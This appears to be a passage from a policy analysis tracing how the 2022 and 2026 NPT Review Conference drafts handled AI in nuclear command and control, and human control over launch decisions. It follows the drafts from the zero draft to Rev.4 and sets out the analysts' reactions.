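Two other items deal with the weapons themselves. In item 19, the nuclear-weapon states acknowledge "grave concerns" about advanced nuclear weapons and new types of delivery systems, and commit to discuss them with other states during the next review cycle. This would cover nuclear-armed hypersonic missiles but would not require the states to stop building them. Burroughs calls it "a very weak commitment indeed", given that Article VI already obliges the parties to negotiate an end to the arms race.

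Item 23 contains the only explicit restraint on technology in the final text. Until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force, all states would refrain from nuclear tests and from "the use of new nuclear weapons technologies". Austria and its partners had asked states to refrain from both developing and using such technologies. Here, as in their paper, the phrase probably covers only new warhead designs.

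### Why no passage addresses AI in command and control

The United Nations text does not mention automation or use the terms "command and control" or "early warning". The closest measures are items 37(b) and 37(c), on crisis communication and decision time. Both deal with how a crisis unfolds, regardless of the equipment the two sides use.

Under item 37(b) the nuclear-weapon states would improve contact between leaders and between militaries, and agree to notify each other and exchange data. Advance notification of a satellite launch could prevent an AI system from mistaking it for a missile attack, and a call between leaders could correct the mistake if it happened. But neither measure affects how a government tests the system or how much officers rely on it.

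Under item 37(c), the five states are asked to "continue to maintain and develop" ways of increasing the time available for decisions. The word "continue" implies they already do this. A government could even cite AI as a way to comply, arguing that faster analysis leaves a leader more time. The item does not address whether the analysis is reliable or whether a person must approve it.

The document arguably covers AI anyway. Item 37 commits the nuclear-weapon states to identify, explore and implement "all risk reduction measures necessary" against miscalculation, misperception, miscommunication and accident. A false alarm from faulty software could fall under several of these. On this reading, a state that found AI in its warning system dangerous would already have to act. However, the nuclear-weapon states would decide for themselves which measures were necessary, and the document contains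 no specific requirement on AI that other governments could accuse them of failing to meet.

The division of work between committees may help explain the gap. Cybersecurity appears in the passages on non-proliferation, where the main concern is protecting material and facilities. Nuclear forces are covered in the disarmament passages, where technology appears as a topic for discussion. The main working papers on nuclear risk also contained no sentence on AI and human control that the conference could have adopted as written. The final text also omits the pledge on human control made by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, although the three had suggested that the conference could endorse it. The reason for this omission does not appear in the available records.

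## What analysts concluded, and how the 2026 drafts compare

Most commentators judged the 2022 text by its disarmament commitments and ignored its single phrase on emerging technologies. The main exception is Heather Williams, who argued that the NPT was neglecting technology. Drafts at the next Review Conference, in 2026, included language on human control and AI, but the president removed it the day before the conference ended.

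### Verdicts on the 2022 text

Analysts most often complained that the nuclear-weapon states had made no measurable commitments. In *Disarmament Needs Determined Action*, an editorial of 16 August for Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2022) criticised the committee drafts for having no timelines, benchmarks or means of holding governments to account. Four days later, in *The Myth of the Middle*, Acheson (2022) reported that France and the United Kingdom had demanded that the word "measurable" be removed from the few places where it appeared. Neither editorial mentions AI, cyber risks or emerging technologies, and nor does ICAN's review of the first drafts. In its statement after the conference, *NPT Review Conference fails to address current security environment* (2022), ICAN criticised the meeting for not condemning Russia's nuclear threats and said that negotiators had significantly weakened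 the draft.

The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy, Divisions Between Nuclear Rivals* (2022) blamed the five nuclear-weapon states for a lack of leadership. It found one specific disarmament commitment with a deadline, for the United States and Russia to pursue a successor to New START before that treaty expired in 2026. Mukhatzhanova identified the same commitment as the only one with a date, and also discussed risk reduction, including the promise to keep weapons at low alert levels. Neither analysis mentions AI, cyber risks or emerging technologies. Batsanov and colleagues discussed technology, but mainly civil nuclear technology such as small reactors.

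Burroughs, in his commentary for the lawyers' group LCNP, did not discuss the technology clause either.

The commentators were writing during the conference or soon after it, when the war in Ukraine and the lack of disarmament commitments were much larger disputes, and a promise to hold talks gave them little to analyse. Their silence on AI therefore does not show that they thought it was harmless. Daryl Kimball, who spoke for the Arms Control Association in 2022, devoted a speech to AI and nuclear weapons in 2026.

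### Williams's case for addressing technology

Before the conference, Williams (2020) gave three reasons in *Remaining relevant* why NPT members had neglected emerging technologies. Other disputes had taken up their attention, including those over the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the collapse of arms control agreements, and Iran and North Korea. Many governments were also reluctant to discuss non-nuclear weapons at NPT meetings, as shown by their arguments in 2017 and 2018 over whether to discuss chemical attacks in Syria. Finally, the treaty's procedures adapt slowly. The second reason applies less to AI in nuclear command and control than to most military technology, because the AI would be part of a nuclear force.

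In her 2024 paper, Williams cited the 2022 draft as evidence that little had changed. By her count, only one of its 27 uses of "technology" concerned the risk of nuclear use or the difficulty of disarmament. She also criticized the stronger sentence that she attributes to the draft, because it did not explain how states would carry out the steps it required.

She describes four ways in which technology affects the treaty:

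- **Greater reliance on nuclear weapons.** A state that falls behind in conventional technology may lean more on its nuclear forces. Her example is Russia, which she expects to do so after its losses in Ukraine.
- **An arms race in quality.** A government that fears an opponent could find and destroy its weapons may build better ones. Williams cites Russian and Chinese work on hypersonic glide vehicles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.
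- **New routes to the bomb.** 3D printing might simplify the production of weapon parts. Williams says that this has not happened yet.
- **Resistance to arms control.** Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot count digital capabilities in the same way.

The first two effects bear most directly on disarmament, though the Russian example is not clear-cut, because heavy battlefield losses could have increased Russia's reliance on nuclear threats whatever technology its opponents had. The fourth point is mainly a reason why the other three effects would be hard to control.

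Williams's main proposal is a science and technology working group within the NPT. One nuclear-weapon state and one non-nuclear-weapon state would co-chair it, for example the United Kingdom and Mexico, or the United States and South Africa. The group would study the risks, develop ways to reduce them and look for beneficial uses. She also wants experts from industry, younger specialists and more states from the Global South to take part. Separately, she suggests that the five nuclear-weapon states jointly commit to keeping a "human in the loop" in nuclear decisions, meaning a person must take part in them. By her count, four of the five had already made such a commitment, alone or with others.

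She acknowledges several objections. The NPT agenda is already full, and work on technology could distract from disarmament and non-proliferation. It could also deepen the division between the five nuclear-weapon states and the many governments that accuse them of breaking their promises. The five may also be unable to discuss technology among themselves. Their talks stopped in 2018 after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England, the war in Ukraine has made dialogue harder still, and not all five are ready to discuss sensitive technologies.

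Williams replies that joint work could narrow the division by giving states without nuclear weapons more say on a subject that nuclear-armed and Western governments usually dominate. She notes that the United Kingdom and Norway have worked together on verifying disarmament. A working group could also meet between conferences, when states already do most NPT work, which largely answers the objection about a full agenda. It answers the objection about distrust less well, because a group without China and Russia could study AI in general but would learn little about their command systems. States that suspect the nuclear powers of avoiding disarmament might also see the group as another delay.

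Another criticism is that the discussion is too negative. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* argues that policymakers concentrate on escalation and overlook positive uses, and that the 2026 conference should cover civilian as well as military technology. Williams similarly suggested in 2020 that AI could find patterns in intelligence data and give leaders more time in a crisis.

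### The worry that risk reduction will replace disarmament

Disarmament advocates object more broadly that risk reduction may take the place of disarmament. Acheson reports that South Africa complained the 2022 draft seemed to accept continued possession of nuclear weapons as long as the nuclear-armed states "exercise care here and there".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a risk. As Williams explains, France uses the term "strategic risk reduction" and concentrates on misperception and unintended escalation between nuclear powers. Others, such as Irma Arguello of the Argentine group NPS Global, also include the dangers of having the weapons at all, like accidents. A rule requiring human control of launch decisions would address one of the dangers France concentrates on but leave the weapons in place.

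France, the United Kingdom and the United States, for example, made their 2022 human control pledge in a paper that, according to the Arms Control Association, tried to distinguish Russia's "irresponsible" nuclear threats from their own "responsible" ones. An opponent of nuclear deterrence could welcome human control and still object to the pledge, because the three states were using it to help justify their arsenals.

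Analysts can support both limits on AI and negotiations to reduce arsenals, as Kimball (July 2026) did in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. He described the human-in-the-loop principle as necessary but insufficient, partly because officers under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. His proposals include physically disconnecting early-warning AI from launch authority and not using AI to choose nuclear targets, both of which go well beyond the 2022 text.

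### How human control reached the 2026 conference

The preparatory meetings of 2023 to 2025 produced no agreed text on AI for the conference to use. After the second meeting, the chair issued the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) under his own authority and stated that it was "not agreed language". The third meeting, in 2025, ended without recommendations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*.

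Human control had meanwhile gained support elsewhere, and Kimball lists several steps. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that keep AI in their command systems under human control. For the 2026 conference itself, Russia reported that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear policy, and the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

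With the 2022 pledge, which covers France and the United Kingdom, all five nuclear-weapon states had now endorsed some form of human control, but not the same form. The American and three-state commitments cover both the decision and the information that reaches a leader, while the Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision.

These statements also did not guarantee that a government would accept similar wording in a multilateral document. Kimball notes that the United States included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons in its 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI, but that the published version does not contain it.

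### From the zero draft to Rev.3

The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated the first draft, called the zero draft, on 6 May. This was much earlier than in 2022, when the first text covering all three pillars appeared four days before the conference ended.

| Date in May 2026 | Draft | Human control | Emerging technologies and AI |
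|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Zero draft | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Measures to reduce risks, including interference with command and control |
| 13 | Rev.1 | Probably kept | Risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| By 18 | Rev.2 | "Full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" | Measures to reduce risks from AI |
| 21 | Rev.3 | Removed | Discussions on "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies; AI not named |
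| By 22 | Rev.4, never put forward for adoption | None | Discussions on "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies; AI not named |

The zero draft already went further than the 2022 text. According to the United Nations, its measures on emerging technologies covered "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces". Forces are entangled when, for example, the same satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack meant to weaken one looks like an attack on the other. The measures also covered interference in communications and command and control, which would include a cyber attack on a nuclear warning network.

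Many states supported the sentence on human control, but several wanted it stronger. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that they wanted nuclear-weapon states to ensure effective human control specifically over decisions to use the weapons. That wording would have been clearer, since a government might interpret control "over nuclear weapons" as little more than keeping warheads secure. Several states also said that the draft did not adequately address AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

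Viet accepted at least part of this criticism. Paragraph 60 of Rev.1 named AI after several states had asked for stronger and more specific language, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Rev.1 lacked the 2022 wording on cybersecurity at nuclear facilities, and some governments said its section on protecting such facilities did not go far enough.

Rev.2 still referred to both human control and AI. Its 19 preambular and 93 operative paragraphs proved too many to negotiate in open session. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that on Monday 18 May, delegations spent two full plenary sessions on the preamble without finishing it.

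Viet then cut the document by more than half, to 45 operative paragraphs and seven preambular ones. Elbahtimy (2026) compares the two versions in *One Day To Go*. Rev.3 did not mention human control or AI, only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in a list of risk reduction topics. Other risk reduction measures became weaker too. The conference would have called on the nuclear-weapon states to "explore voluntary measures" instead of urging them to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war. Viet also removed the references to low alert levels and to agreements on notification and data exchange.

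With these changes, Viet was probably trying to remove wording that one or more governments would not accept. The need for a shorter text does not fully explain them, because a sentence on human control would have taken up little space, and he replaced the language on AI with a milder phrase instead of deleting it.

### Who opposed the language on AI

According to an InDepthNews opinion article, only Russia had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. Elbahtimy refers to "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI" but does not name them. Russia is therefore the only identified opponent, but the evidence comes from one article.

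Russia's reported opposition is hard to explain by its stated policy, since it called human judgement decisive in its own report to the conference. No available account gives its reasons, but it may have objected to the emphasis on AI, to the words "full and effective", or to accepting an international commitment on a matter it considers national policy.

The other nuclear-weapon states may also have contributed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, write that the five worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons, but do not say that this effort extended to AI. Rev.3 also included the statement that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures" for reducing risk, which resembles China's 2022 argument against a detailed list. This suggests that Viet was responding to more than Russian objections,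 though China may not have asked for the phrase.

Switzerland and other middle powers had sought a stronger framework for risk reduction throughout the conference. Elbahtimy expected Rev.3 to disappoint them.

### How the 2026 conference ended

The conference failed on 22 May, when Viet announced there was no consensus and did not submit Rev.4 for adoption. He called the wording on Iran "a very important reason", but acknowledged difficulties in more than one section. Paragraph 15 permanently ruled out an Iranian nuclear weapon. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the document. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

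Viet had already removed paragraphs on North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia plant in the final round, apparently because of Russian objections. The United Nations reports that the United States said it had been ready to accept Rev.4. None of these accounts gives AI as a reason for the failure.

Rev.4 ended up close to the 2022 text on technology. Both provided for discussion of emerging technologies without naming AI or requiring human control. Rev.4's phrase "risks and benefits" is slightly more specific than the 2022 draft's "potential implications", but its commitment was weaker because the measures were voluntary, while the 2022 draft would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to intensify their dialogue.

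The 2026 draft had stronger and more detailed provisions for follow-up than the 2022 text, which also provided time to discuss national reports. Under Rev.3, future Review Conferences would have held a session on each nuclear-weapon state's national report, and the UN disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. Rev.4 still provided for structured discussion of the reports. The American and Russian reports both included statements on human control, so other governments could have asked how the two countries put those statements into practice.

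The United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China opposed it, and Viet found no consensus. The next preparatory meeting is due in 2028 and the next Review Conference in 2031.
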